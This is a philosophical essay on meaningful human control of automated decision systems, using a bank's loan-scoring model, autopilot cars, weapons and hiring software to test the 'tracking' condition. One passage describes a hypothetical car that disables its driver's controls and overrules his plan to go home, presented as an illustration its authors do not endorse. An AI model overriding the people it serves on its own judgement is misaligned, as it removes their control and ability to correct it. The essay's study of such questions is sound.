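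The applicant is the hardest candidate to assess. She isn't responsible for the lender's decisions, so it would be odd to call her the overseer, but a process that can't take account of what she says seems defective. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) reports a related argument by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio about AI systems that generate content. They argue that letting users participate does not amount to meaningful human control if the system admits only the preferences its model can recognise and excludes people's other experiences and values. A loan form can have the same effect, since the driver can fill in every field and still have nowhere to mention her promotion.

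We can explain what has gone wrong without making her a controller. If the risk committee would want a promotion to count once the committee heard about it, the lender is failing to track the committee's own reasons. If the committee wouldn't care, the driver may still have a complaint about fairness, but it would be about the committee's policy.

### Near and remote reasons

Even a single person usually has many reasons for the same action. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take this idea from the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished doing something intentionally, such as opening a door, from the further intention with which someone does it, such as stealing something from the flat, and from an intention to do something later. Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future are typically part of larger plans, which coordinate what people do over time and with each other.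 Joseph Raz treated rules and norms as reasons that structure people's plans in a similar way. Donald Davidson called the resulting flexibility the "accordion effect", because one can describe and explain the same action more narrowly or more broadly.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use these ideas to order reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to the behaviour and usually simple, like a driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more remote and usually more complex. The driver may steer right to leave the motorway, in order to get home, in order to be rested for work the next day, and so on. Values and social norms are further away still. The lender's reasons could be arranged like this, from near to remote:

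1. to refuse this application;
2. to refuse every applicant whose estimated probability of default is above 8%;
3. to keep this year's losses within a limit;
4. to keep the bank solvent;
5. to protect borrowers and depositors from reckless lending.

Different people typically hold reasons at different distances. A loan officer would be concerned with the first, the risk committee with the second and third, the board with the fourth and the legislator with the last. The scale is continuous, and only the order matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars, which turns away from a crater about 14 minutes after the person decides to turn it. The intention to turn is still the most proximal reason, because the delay affects all the other reasons too.

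Remote reasons affect behaviour through nearer ones. The committee's wish to limit losses affects the delivery driver only through the cut-off. But the person with the remote reason need not have any of the nearer ones. A train passenger can plan to arrive at a certain time without any intention about when the train should brake, and the committee can want low losses without an opinion about any particular driver's van.

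A system can follow near reasons very well but fail to follow remote ones. The main example is a dual-mode car, which the driver can steer manually or leave to drive itself under supervision. In 2016, the sensors of a Tesla Model S on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car hit the lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla pointed out that the driver was supposed to stay alert and had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

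The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time and turned if he had turned the wheel, and it switched modes when he told it to, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that it responded well to his proximal reasons. But two of his reasons conflicted. He wanted to give up the steering, as his long absence from the controls showed, and he wanted to arrive safely. The car responded to the first reason but not the second, partly because it could not detect the lorry. It also could not detect that he was unable to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he failed to react. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the car respond to reasons it previously missed.

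This kind of failure can be invisible in individual decisions. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is reasonable because the slot is full or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of the declined requests come from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring them and would object to the pattern, but she wouldn't notice it by checking one refusal at a time. Similarly, each of a lender's refusals could be correct under the cut-off, while together they exclude nearly all the small traders the bank has promised to serve.

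When reasons at different distances conflict, a system needs some way to decide between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm as an example:

1. Set aside any reason that conflicts with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, follow the most proximal.

They illustrate it with two imaginary drivers. Lucy dislikes the autopilot and drives home herself in thick fog. The car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck she can't see, then takes over and steers around the wreck. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John is using the autopilot when his car reaches the same accident. He knows he ought to help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help. It overrules even his plan to go home, because a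 duty to rescue is more distal than that plan.

Both cars meet the tracking condition if the relevant reasons are the ones the algorithm prioritizes. But if John is the relevant human, his car fails it badly. The car can still be under human control, since it responds to the reasons of the people who imposed the duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim that cars should behave like this. A different algorithm could give the driver more freedom. They say that which reasons to track "remains a normative question" about which reasonable people may disagree.

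The algorithm also treats more distal reasons as more important. That seems right when the law overrules the risk committee, or the committee overrules an officer who wants to do a friend a favour. But suppose the board plans to double the bank's lending within five years, and the officer sees that an applicant can't afford the loan. The board's plan is more distal, so the algorithm would give it priority. People can use the scale to identify a conflict, but they need some other argument to settle it.

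### What people want and what they have reason to do

Veluwenkamp objects that most items on the proximity scale are not reasons. Intentions, plans, goals and norms are related to reasons, but an intention to refuse an application isn't itself a consideration in favour of refusing it. The difference matters to designers because people can have intentions that don't fit their goals, and plans they have good reason to abandon.

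He thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous because "reason" can mean two things. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On Davidson's account it consists of a belief and a desire, so it is a state of the person's mind. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and on the dominant view it is a fact. If the head of credit refuses people with short job tenure because she believes they tend to default, she has a motivating reason to refuse them. Whether she has a normative reason depends on whether they do tend to default.

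She can be wrong about the facts, like Alida, who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain. Or she can know the facts but misjudge what they give her reason to do, for example by treating an applicant's accent as a reason to refuse. Both kinds of mistake can occur at any point on the proximity scale, from an officer's decision about a single applicant to the board's five-year plan.

The ambiguity changes what the lender has to do. When the head of credit is right about whether short tenure predicts default, both readings require the model to count short tenure if it does and ignore it if it doesn't. The readings diverge when she is mistaken. If she gives up a correct assumption, the motivating reading requires the model to change with her, while the normative reading requires it to stay as it is. If she keeps believing a false one, the motivating reading requires the model to keep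 refusing people on that ground.

Most writers on the tracking condition seem to have motivating reasons in mind. Veluwenkamp cites a paper on convoys of automated lorries that uses "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain human behaviour, and one on smart homes that sometimes uses the word for intentions. He argues that this must be a mistake, because the theory gets its plausibility from accounts of individual responsibility, which are about normative reasons. He considers a drug addict with irresistible desires. She wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it, so she has a motivating reason and acts on it. If control meant responding to motivating reasons, she would be in control. But she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop, such as the prospect of a better life. The same is true of people under hypnosis, who also act on beliefs and desires.

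The argument shows that following whatever moves a person at the time isn't enough for control. It may not show that the reasons have to be facts independent of what the person thinks. An addict who wants to quit and an agoraphobic who accepts that he ought to go out and help also fail to act on their own considered judgement, so one could understand tracking as responding to the reasons that people would endorse after reflection. Some philosophers believe that all normative reasons depend on motivation in some way. Veluwenkamp replies that, on the more plausible versions of this view, the tracking condition should refer to the motivations people would have in ideal circumstances, so tracking their actual intentions would still be wrong.

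The normative reading also conflicts with what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about the commander who knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully. They hold that the weapon tracks her reasons, but there is no good reason for her attack.

Kozlovski worries that the normative reading would make machines too intrusive. In his example, a gambling addict has no good reason to go to the casino, but it seems wrong for a car to refuse to take him. One remedy is to exclude certain reasons from the car's consideration through the moral operational design domain, the boundary that people set around a system's proper use. Designers could decide, for instance, that a car should never evaluate its passenger's choice of destination. Similarly, a lender could decide that its model should assess whether a borrower can repay but not whether a new kitchen is a wise purchase. This handles the casino case, but it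 requires someone to decide first which bad choices a system should ignore.

### Whose control, if everyone has the same reasons?

If tracking is about normative reasons, the question of whose reasons count becomes harder, because only some of these reasons are tied to particular people. Veluwenkamp illustrates the difference with a drive to see his mother. If the reason to go is that she is *his* mother, it is agent-relative, and a stranger doesn't have it. If the reason is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting her has the same reason. Classical utilitarianism and many other theories that judge actions by their consequences treat all moral reasons as agent-neutral.

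He then argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.
4. So meaningful human control is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

He supports the first premise by pointing to the worry that gave rise to the theory. Robert Sparrow had argued in 2007 that it is wrong to send autonomous weapons to war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Answering Sparrow requires that a responsible person exists and that others can find out who it is. Suppose an account said that a weapon is under meaningful human control whenever it chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties is an admirable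 aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the account would not show who should answer for it.

The second premise describes what supporters of the theory say. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want to identify whose reasons a system follows because this helps determine who controls it. The paper on lorry convoys goes further and holds drivers fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle fully responds to their intentions.

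The third premise can be put in symbols. Let N(x) be the set of normative reasons that a person x has in the circumstances. If all reasons are agent-neutral, then

N(operator) = N(designer) = N(anyone else in the same circumstances).

A car that responds to everything in N(operator) also responds to everything in N(designer), so its responsiveness can't show that one of them controls it and the other doesn't. Likewise, if the reason to refuse an unaffordable loan is simply that it would cause suffering, then the bank's head of credit, the regulator and the manager of a rival bank all have this reason. A model that responds to it tracks all of them equally, even though the rival has nothing to do with the decision. Motivating reasons avoid this problem because they are states of mind, which belong to particular people.

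The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Supporters of the theory could also accept the conclusion and say that some reasons are tied to particular people. Many already write as if this were true. Veluwenkamp considers this a serious drawback, because the theory would then conflict with a large family of moral theories. Supporters could instead return to motivating reasons, but then theories of individual responsibility would no longer support the condition, and they would have to justify it in some other way.

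He prefers to drop the second premise. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, whoever has those reasons, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. He therefore thinks the framework needs reasons tied to particular agents only if tracking is supposed to help show whose control it is.

His solution seems to remove much of the human control from the tracking condition. A bank could satisfy the condition by buying a model that responds correctly to all the good reasons for and against lending, even if nobody at the bank could influence the model. The tracing condition would then make the head of credit answerable for decisions that might be good but would have been the same whatever she decided.

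### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues accept that tracking is about normative reasons and try to tie these reasons to people through their roles. They draw on Michael Hardimon, who argued that some obligations belong to a social position and apply to whoever occupies it. The research leader in their example must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. A stranger has neither obligation. Confidentiality rules may have an agent-neutral justification, but they apply to her because of her position. The reasons her AI agent must follow are therefore agent-relative, and in following them it follows *her* reasons.

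Assigning reasons by role works well for a bank at first. The head of credit has a reason to keep losses within the limit because that is her job, and the manager of a rival bank has no such reason. When she leaves, her successor acquires that reason, so the bank doesn't lose control of its model merely because she has been replaced. A role can also give people the authority to create reasons. When the risk committee lowers the limit on losses, its decision gives the staff a normative reason to lend more cautiously, even if the committee is somewhat too worried about the economy. This narrows the gap between motivating and normative reasons, at least while the committee stays within its authority.

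Roles are less useful for distinguishing between people inside the bank. Suppose the board moves responsibility for affordability from the head of credit to the compliance officer, and the standard and the refusals stay the same. The reason now belongs to a different person, but the lender's response to applicants doesn't show this. The change would show if one of the two wanted a stricter standard, because the model would now follow the compliance officer. So the reply is most convincing for reasons that depend on someone's authority to decide. If two people's roles only require them to respect the same fact, tracking still doesn't distinguish between them.

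One person can also hold conflicting roles. Baum and colleagues mention a supervisor who owes her funder a report on the same day that her student needs urgent help. The head of credit has a similar problem if her employer expects growth and her professional obligations require her to turn down borrowers who would struggle. Her roles explain why she has both reasons, but not which one the model should follow. Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to settle such conflicts in a written agenda that she can revise. They also note that a person whose private standard is stricter than her institution's has to choose which one the system will follow.

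The greatest difficulty in applying the account to the bank is that Baum and colleagues limit it to one person supervising one or more AI agents. They exclude oversight shared by several people and oversight by an institution. Bank lending usually involves both, since a committee sets the cut-off, other people maintain the model, and the bank is the lender. Baum and colleagues say that the technical side of their proposal could accommodate several overseers, but the analysis of responsibility doesn't extend easily. The reply to Veluwenkamp was supposed to protect that analysis. For now, the appeal to roles answers his objection in the case of the research leader, but gives a bank only a promising start.

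### When the reasons leave more than one decision open

Kozlovski argues that reasons do not always determine what a system should do, even when we know whose reasons and which kind of reasons matter. The discussion so far has assumed that they do. He starts from Ruth Chang's account, on which the rationality of a choice depends on how the reasons for and against the options compare. Options are always compared in some respect, such as taste in a choice between sushi and pizza. On this account, a person should choose the option that is better overall and may pick at random between two that are exactly equal.

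Both of these may be false. Joseph Raz believed that people mostly have several options they could reasonably choose or pass over, and that many such options are neither better than one another nor equal. Suppose a credit union has enough money left for one business loan. A bakery has steady sales and will almost certainly repay. A physiotherapist who wants to open the town's first practice is a greater risk, but would provide something the town lacks. The manager finds neither application better. If they were equal, a trivial improvement, such as £10 more in interest from the bakery, should make the bakery the better choice. It doesn't, so they probably weren't equal.

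The lack of a common unit doesn't explain this by itself. There is no unit of justice, but Kozlovski points out that rejecting immigrants because of their names is clearly less just than using fair quotas. Only some comparisons fail to give a winner. He thinks such cases are common, and he includes business loans among the decisions where they matter.

A reader commenting on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post about this problem, finds it implausible that people could act on incommensurable values, because every action involves some trade-off between them. The manager who lends to the bakery does reveal a trade-off, but this doesn't show that her reasons required it. She would have revealed the opposite trade-off by lending to the physiotherapist, and that might have been just as reasonable.

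Kozlovski's main cases are about hiring. Herbert, a human resources executive, interviews and ranks the candidates for a job and chooses Abigail. April, another candidate, complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity. Herbert made the decision, so an investigating panel can ask him to explain it and blame him if April is right. In a second version, which Kozlovski takes from a 2022 paper on explainable AI, Herbert rejects April because an accredited program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, but he has good grounds for trusting it and can't see how it reached its recommendation. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination. Herbert can't explain the discrimination either, beyond saying that he followed the program, and it reveals nothing about his values.

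Kozlovski adds in a footnote that April might turn out to have forged her diploma. Rejecting her would then have been correct, but only by coincidence. The program would also have rejected her if the diploma had been genuine, so it didn't track the reason that made the decision right.

Kozlovski uses Herbert mostly to discuss tracing, but the example also shows why open choices are a problem for tracking. Suppose Abigail has more experience, April has better ideas, and the reasons allow the company to hire either. The program can cite Abigail's experience as a good reason to hire her. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana because it is creamy. When the user asks about the pear, the planner replies that its sweetness is a good reason too, but repeats that the banana is creamy. That doesn't explain why it recommended the banana over the pear. A biased program could likewise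 decide every open case against Black women and give an acceptable reason each time.

Kozlovski argues that no existing proposal for tracking deals with cases where the reasons fail to settle the choice. Restricting tracking to normative reasons doesn't help, because the reasons that fail to settle a choice are often good ones. A moral operational design domain removes some reasons from consideration, but those that remain can still leave several options open. He also doubts that the proximity scale can help, because giving each reason a value would require a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines a program that calculates the best response to a mutiny from the soldiers' grievances, the state of the unit and the officer in command. It could produce a number, but he thinks the exercise would be absurd, since several responses might be defensible.

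His criticism of the scale is partly unfair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity isn't an absolute value and that only the order of reasons matters, so their algorithm needs no common unit. But the order can't settle every case, because the credit union's wish for safe loans and its wish to serve the town may be equally remote from the decision. Disagreement between people also doesn't show that the reasons are open. The risk committee and the loan officer may each be certain that the reasons favour one decision, and one of them may be right.

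### What tracking could require in an open case

The two conditionals that define tracking apply to a reason strong enough to settle the matter, so they don't cover the manager's choice. It isn't hard to extend them. Let E(R) be the set of decisions that the overseer's reasons R leave open. A system tracks those reasons if

- it makes a decision that belongs to E(R); and
- if the reasons had been R′ instead, it would have made a decision that belongs to E(R′).

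For the credit union, E(R) contains lending to the bakery and lending to the physiotherapist, and either would satisfy the condition. If the manager learned that the bakery had falsified its accounts, only lending to the physiotherapist would remain, and a system that still chose the bakery would fail the condition. When the reasons leave only one decision open, the condition amounts to the original requirement. It doesn't say how to choose when several decisions remain.

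Kozlovski suggests that a system could detect open cases and pass them to a person. Chang's theory gives a reason to do this. She thinks that when options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, people can create a new reason to choose one by committing themselves to it. If the manager commits the credit union to bringing new services to the town, later decisions have a further reason to track. On this view, a program can't make that commitment for her, because committing is an exercise of her own agency.

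Open cases are hard to find. A scoring model gives every applicant a number, so it always appears to rank them. Sending the manager all applicants within half a percentage point of the cut-off would catch borderline cases about risk, but the physiotherapist's score might be far from the cut-off. Kozlovski also reports a proposal that AI systems should make no recommendation in open cases. If open cases are as common as he believes, the system might not be of much use.

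Some philosophers think such cases arise because the comparison is vague. It may be unclear whether Alex is balder than Bobby until someone decides whether "balder" refers to the number of hairs or to the area they cover. One can then arbitrarily choose one precise meaning in advance and apply it. The credit union could decide that the "better" loan is the one with the lower probability of default, in which case the bakery gets the money. The physiotherapist would have got it if the manager had chosen new services as the criterion, so the decision follows a human's choice.

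A score with a cut-off already works this way, although lenders may not think of the cut-off as partly arbitrary. The rule is easy to apply and predictable, and applicants can find out what it is. But it can make a partly arbitrary choice look as if the reasons required it. Kozlovski fears that assigning exact weights imposes a structure on the decision that the reasons don't have, and an officer who sees only a ranking will have little cause to question it.

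**Chance.** The manager could draw lots. A coin toss that decided every application would not track any reasons, but a lottery between the bakery and the physiotherapist is different, because the reasons determine who enters it. If the bakery had falsified its accounts, it would not be in the draw. However, the usual argument for random picking concerns exactly equal options, and these two applications are not exactly equal. A manager who cares about the town may reasonably feel that she ought to take a position instead of leaving the decision to luck.

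These methods can produce very different results over many decisions, even when each decision is acceptable. If the credit union always prefers the applicant with the lower probability of default, new businesses will lose every open case, whereas a lottery would give them some of the loans. If its members founded the credit union partly to help new businesses, it has a remote reason to avoid this pattern, even though none of its near reasons forbids it. The tracking condition then has to apply to the whole series of loans as well as to each one.

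## Why human control fails when a system does not track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system that fails the tracking condition is not under meaningful human control, however efficient it is and even if it achieves morally worthy goals. They support this mainly by comparing such a system to someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a phobia, who causes her actions but lacks rational control over them.

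The comparison suggests an argument, though they never write it out in steps. For the head of credit, it would go roughly like this:

1. Meaningful human control over a decision is the kind of control that makes a person properly responsible for it.
2. A person has that kind of control only if the mechanism that produces the decision responds to her reasons.
3. When she decides through an automated system, the system is part of that mechanism.
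4. If the system does not track her reasons, it would reach the same decisions whatever her reasons were.
5. So the mechanism does not respond to her reasons (from 3 and 4).
6. So she may cause the decisions, but she does not have meaningful control over them (from 1, 2 and 5).

A critic has to reject one of the premises, or accept the conclusion and argue that losing this kind of control doesn't matter much.

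### Testing the premises

Premise 4 overstates what a failure of tracking is. If a botched update doubles a penalty that the head of credit wanted to remove, the refusals change with her reasons, but in the wrong direction. When the conditional R □→ A is false, it follows only that R could have held and the system might not have done A. The premise should therefore be that, without tracking, she could have had a decisive reason for another decision and the system might not have made it.

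This weaker premise supports the conclusion if such failures are common but not if they are rare, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control requires only moderate responsiveness to reasons. A lender that misses one decisive reason in ten thousand violates the exact conditional, but it would be odd to compare that lender to a drug addict.

Premise 1, which ties control to responsibility, is partly a matter of definition. In the weapons debate, the principle was that humans should remain in control of, "and thus morally responsible for", the relevant decisions. Kozlovski divides responsibility into accountability (being a fair target for blame or sanctions), answerability (being in a position to explain or justify the decision), and attributability (whether the decision reflects the person's own values). Suppose the model keeps penalizing short job tenure after the head of credit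 has rejected that assumption. The refusals no longer reflect her values. She can explain them by pointing to the old policy, but she can't justify them. Whether she is to blame depends on facts such as whether she has asked anyone to change the model.

Free will sceptics would object to premise 1 more radically. They think nobody is ever morally responsible for anything, so on their view nobody could have meaningful control, with or without computers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no position on this dispute and borrow Fischer and Ravizza's theory "whatever its merits as a theory of responsibility". This is slightly strange, because if the theory is wrong about responsibility, it's unclear why the control it describes should be the kind that grounds responsibility. Still, a sceptic can see a difference between an agoraphobic who can't bring himself to go out and help and someone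 who stays in because he can't be bothered, and might want banks to resemble the second person in this respect.

Hobbes and Hume would have rejected premise 2. They thought that people are responsible for what their own desires, intentions and character cause them to do, as long as no outside force compels them. On this view, a manager who deliberately moves a cut-off controls the resulting refusals, whether or not the process could respond to reasons. The usual answer is that a seriously mentally disordered person may act on her own desires without being responsible. The cases of drugs and phobia support this answer, and it seems right that causing something intentionally isn't enough for responsibility.

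It is less clear that responsibility requires the mechanism to respond to reasons at the moment of the decision. Fischer and Ravizza treat potent drugs as an excuse only for someone who isn't to blame for being under their influence. A man who takes a drug knowing what it will make him do has no excuse. A head of credit who installs a model that nobody can alter for five years is more like him than like the agoraphobic. In the third year her reasons make no difference to the model's refusals, so she doesn't control them, but she is responsible for them because she knowingly chose a model she couldn't change. The argument therefore shows that control has failed, but not that nobody is responsible.

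Premise 3 makes the system part of the mechanism, not just a consequence of her decision, because a scoring model makes new decisions every day for years. An archer controls her shot even though she can't recall the arrow after changing her mind. But the model is more like an assistant who keeps shooting at whatever the archer pointed to on his first morning. She controlled the first shot, but her control over the later ones depends on whether he would stop or change targets if she had reason to want that.

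### When the system is better than people

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is inadequate for the task, a human supervisor can't tell which of the computer's decisions to accept. She added that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right, which makes them slow to notice when it is wrong.

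It seems to follow that, for high-stakes decisions, people should rely only on tools that are clearly better than a competent human, and should then let them run unsupervised, as drivers do with an automatic gearbox. If a model predicted loan defaults far better than any loan officer, there would be little point in an officer checking it, and perhaps it wouldn't matter whether its decisions responded to anybody's reasons.

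A system's good record doesn't show why it succeeds. Besides the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an alleged military case. Software seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, but in its training pictures many of the enemy tanks stood under clouds and many of the friendly ones under clear skies. Such software could outperform human observers for as long as the same weather pattern happened to hold. This possibility is a good reason to be cautious about a new tool with a short record, but it gives little reason to doubt the gearbox, which has worked in all kinds of weather for decades.

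A more general problem is that a tool is better than people at a particular task, which may not be the decision it is used to make. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee reported in 2017 that software had predicted the US Supreme Court's rulings with 75% accuracy, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. But rulings can be predicted from things that are not legal reasons, such as which lower court the case came from, so this accuracy does not justify replacing the court with the software. Likewise, a model that predicts default perfectly may not be good at deciding whom to lend to. If the bank decided to accept more risk to help new businesses, the predictions would be as accurate as before, but the old cut-off would refuse the people the bank now wanted to lend to.

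Reliability can make supervision unnecessary, but tracking does not require anyone to supervise each decision. The bank could let a highly reliable model run unsupervised and still make sure that the cut-off changes when the bank's aims change.

### Is a veto enough?

Perhaps the head of credit needs only the power to stop the system. She would step in if she had a decisive reason against what it was doing, and as long as she doesn't step in, one could say that she consents to its decisions.

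Switching off the model stops its good decisions along with its bad ones, so only a strong reason can justify using the off switch. The delivery driver's promotion is a reason to grant one loan, but not to halt all lending. A veto over individual loans is more precise, but an officer can use it only to block loans the model would grant, not to approve applicants the model refuses.

A power to overrule the model either way would solve this on paper. In practice, it depends on whether the person would use the power when there was reason to. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes systems in which a human formally decides but only rubber-stamps the output, and calls this "quasi-automation". He discusses three cases:

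- **Self-driving cars.** A driver typically needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control from the car, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. She can't prevent an accident that develops faster than that.
- **Border searches.** Software uses booking records and social media data to pick out air passengers who might be criminals. Police officers may ignore a suggestion in theory, but Wagner thinks they follow them all, partly because each search also helps to test the software.
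- **Content moderation.** Facebook's moderators had a few seconds for each item, and other software checked their decisions for consistency.

The evidence for these cases is uneven. Several studies of drivers support the takeover times. The claim about the police rests partly on conversations with informed people. Wagner's figure of 12 seconds per traveller is an average for EU border guards in general, not for officers dealing with these suggestions.

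Wagner lists seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It is more likely when the person has little time or poor qualifications, lacks support or information, or has to adapt to the system instead of the other way round. Heavy liability also makes it more likely, since the company may want someone to take the blame. Finally, the person should have the authority to change decisions and should regularly do so. If she almost always agrees with the machine, Wagner thinks her influence is very likely insufficient.

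Whether an officer exercises control depends on whether she would disagree with the model when she had reason to. Rare disagreement is suspicious, but an officer who agrees with a very good model 99% of the time may be paying close attention. An officer who regularly overrules the model to meet a quota isn't exercising control.

In aviation, a veto can work reasonably well. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that make them swerve away from other aircraft. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and airlines have policies about when they should, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that a pilot has to check in advance, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and later finds that he can't avoid a collision, he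 may be responsible for it. Designers must not make the check unduly difficult. Under these conditions the veto helps the aircraft as a whole track the pilot's reasons, so it is a way of meeting the tracking condition rather than a substitute for it.

### Other purposes of control

Premise 1 rests on the assumption that the purpose of control is responsibility. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, complains that people who call for meaningful control usually discuss who should exercise it and when, without asking what it is for. She distinguishes five purposes, each requiring a different arrangement. The last column of the table describes what would happen to each purpose if the lender's model stopped tracking the head of credit's reasons.

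| Purpose | What control involves, according to Davidovic | Effect of a tracking failure at the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and precision | A human wherever tests show that this reduces errors | Possibly none, if the model still predicts default well |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of responsibility; for accountability, sometimes just a way to find out why a decision went one way | She no longer guides the refusals, but the bank may still be liable and people can still find out why the model refused someone |
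| Morality and dignity | For lethal decisions, usually a human as the final link in the chain | None, because no human made the final decision before either |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Enough understanding for the people affected to consent or object | None, if applicants can still challenge a refusal |
| Institutional stability | Sometimes only the appearance of control | None until people find out |

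A tracking failure need not defeat every purpose of human control, and a system that tracks perfectly may still serve some of those purposes badly. For example, someone who thinks that leaving an end-of-life decision to a computer violates the patient's dignity will still object even if the computer follows the hospital's reasons exactly.

Davidovic thinks that software can sometimes provide accountability. Her example is LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used to explain their classifiers' predictions. Such a method might show that the model refused an applicant because of her short job tenure. If the head of credit no longer believes that tenure matters, this correct explanation is also evidence that the refusals are no longer under her control. Davidovic holds that responsibility, however, requires a human, at least for now, because people can't meaningfully hold a machine responsible.

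Human control has purposes besides grounding responsibility, which limits the argument's conclusion but doesn't refute the argument. A bank whose system fails to track the relevant human reasons has lost the control that grounds responsibility. Separate arguments are needed to show that the bank has also become unsafe, or that it has wronged its applicants by denying them a say.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

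Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent does, but no human can rightly be blamed. They use "artificial agents" to mean both autonomous machines and organisations such as companies.

They argue that people see gaps where there are none because they overlook two possibilities. Sometimes nobody is to blame because nobody did anything blameworthy. A person might have a justification, like someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move because his own mother needs urgent care. Or the person might have an excuse, such as coercion or ignorance that wasn't their fault. If everyone has a defence of this kind, what happened may just be an accident. In other cases somebody is to blame indirectly, like a drunk driver who could have prevented the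 crash while he was still sober.

This seems to handle many lending cases. If nobody could have known that short tenure had stopped predicting default, the mistaken refusals are unfortunate but blameless. If the head of credit signed a contract that she knew would prevent corrections, she is indirectly to blame for the errors she can't correct. Harder cases arise when many employees each make a mistake too small to deserve blame. David Copp argues that we should blame the organisation itself when every member has an excuse or justification and it is implausible that nobody is to blame. A bank could be blameworthy in this way, but blaming it doesn't give any human control over its refusals.

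Supporters of meaningful human control think the responsibility gap is a real problem. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* criticizes both "fatalism", which treats the gap as new and intractable, and "deflationism", which dismisses it as a false problem. It also rejects "solutionism", the hope that new technical or legal tools will be enough, and recommends designing whole systems of people and technology for meaningful human control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* suggests that the dispute partly repeats an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, should matter in a theory of responsibility. If so, further facts about AI won't resolve it.

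Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer to speak of control gaps. A control gap arises when an agent's causal control over what happens exceeds its moral control, meaning its ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Such gaps are dangerous because they expose people to unacceptable risks, even if no harm has occurred yet and regardless of who would be to blame for it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

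This dispute doesn't undermine the argument for tracking, which doesn't assume that responsibility gaps exist. But if the problem is a control gap, a tracking failure matters mainly because of the risk to applicants, and tracking is one remedy among several. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list meaningful human control alongside safety engineering, social control and turning artificial agents into moral agents. For example, a bank might cap repayments at a fixed share of income. The cap wouldn't make the model track the head of credit's reasons, but it might reduce the risk of ruinous loans to an acceptable level.

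A bank's procedures determine who gets a loan. If those procedures can't respond to reasons that its own staff recognise, the bank has a control gap, meaning it has more causal control than moral control. It isn't obvious that the scoring model can have a control gap of its own, because a formula with fixed weights is hardly an agent.

### The commander and the crude model

A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war is a difficult case for the tracking condition. The weapon doesn't respond to important moral reasons or to much of its environment, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count it as tracking because it responds to the commander's own reasons and to the features of the environment that she wants it to.

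It would be perverse if someone who planned an attack that went as she intended could excuse herself by saying that the weapon was out of control.

But the answer is less clear when we consider what would have happened if the commander had wanted to spare civilians. If the weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, it would still have attacked them once launched, but she wouldn't have launched it. Her reasons affect the decision to use the weapon but not what it does afterwards. If another commander uses the same weapon in the false belief that it can obey the law, tracking fails, although the weapon hasn't changed.

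The verdict therefore depends on how much the commander knows. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, has described what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. A commander who knows that her weapon sometimes breaks the law, but has no idea when, falls somewhere between the two clear cases.

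The case also fits awkwardly with the definition, which refers to the moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that deciding which reasons are relevant means deciding which norms the system should follow. The laws of war are surely relevant to an attack. Perhaps the weapon is best described as under the commander's control but not under the control of the state whose rules she is breaking.

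Suppose a bank knowingly buys a crude model that considers only salary and job tenure. The directors know it will refuse loans to many people who would have repaid them, but they would rather lose those customers than pay for a better model. If the weapon tracks the commander's reasons, then the model seems to track the directors' reasons, because they would have bought a different model had they cared more about the lost customers.

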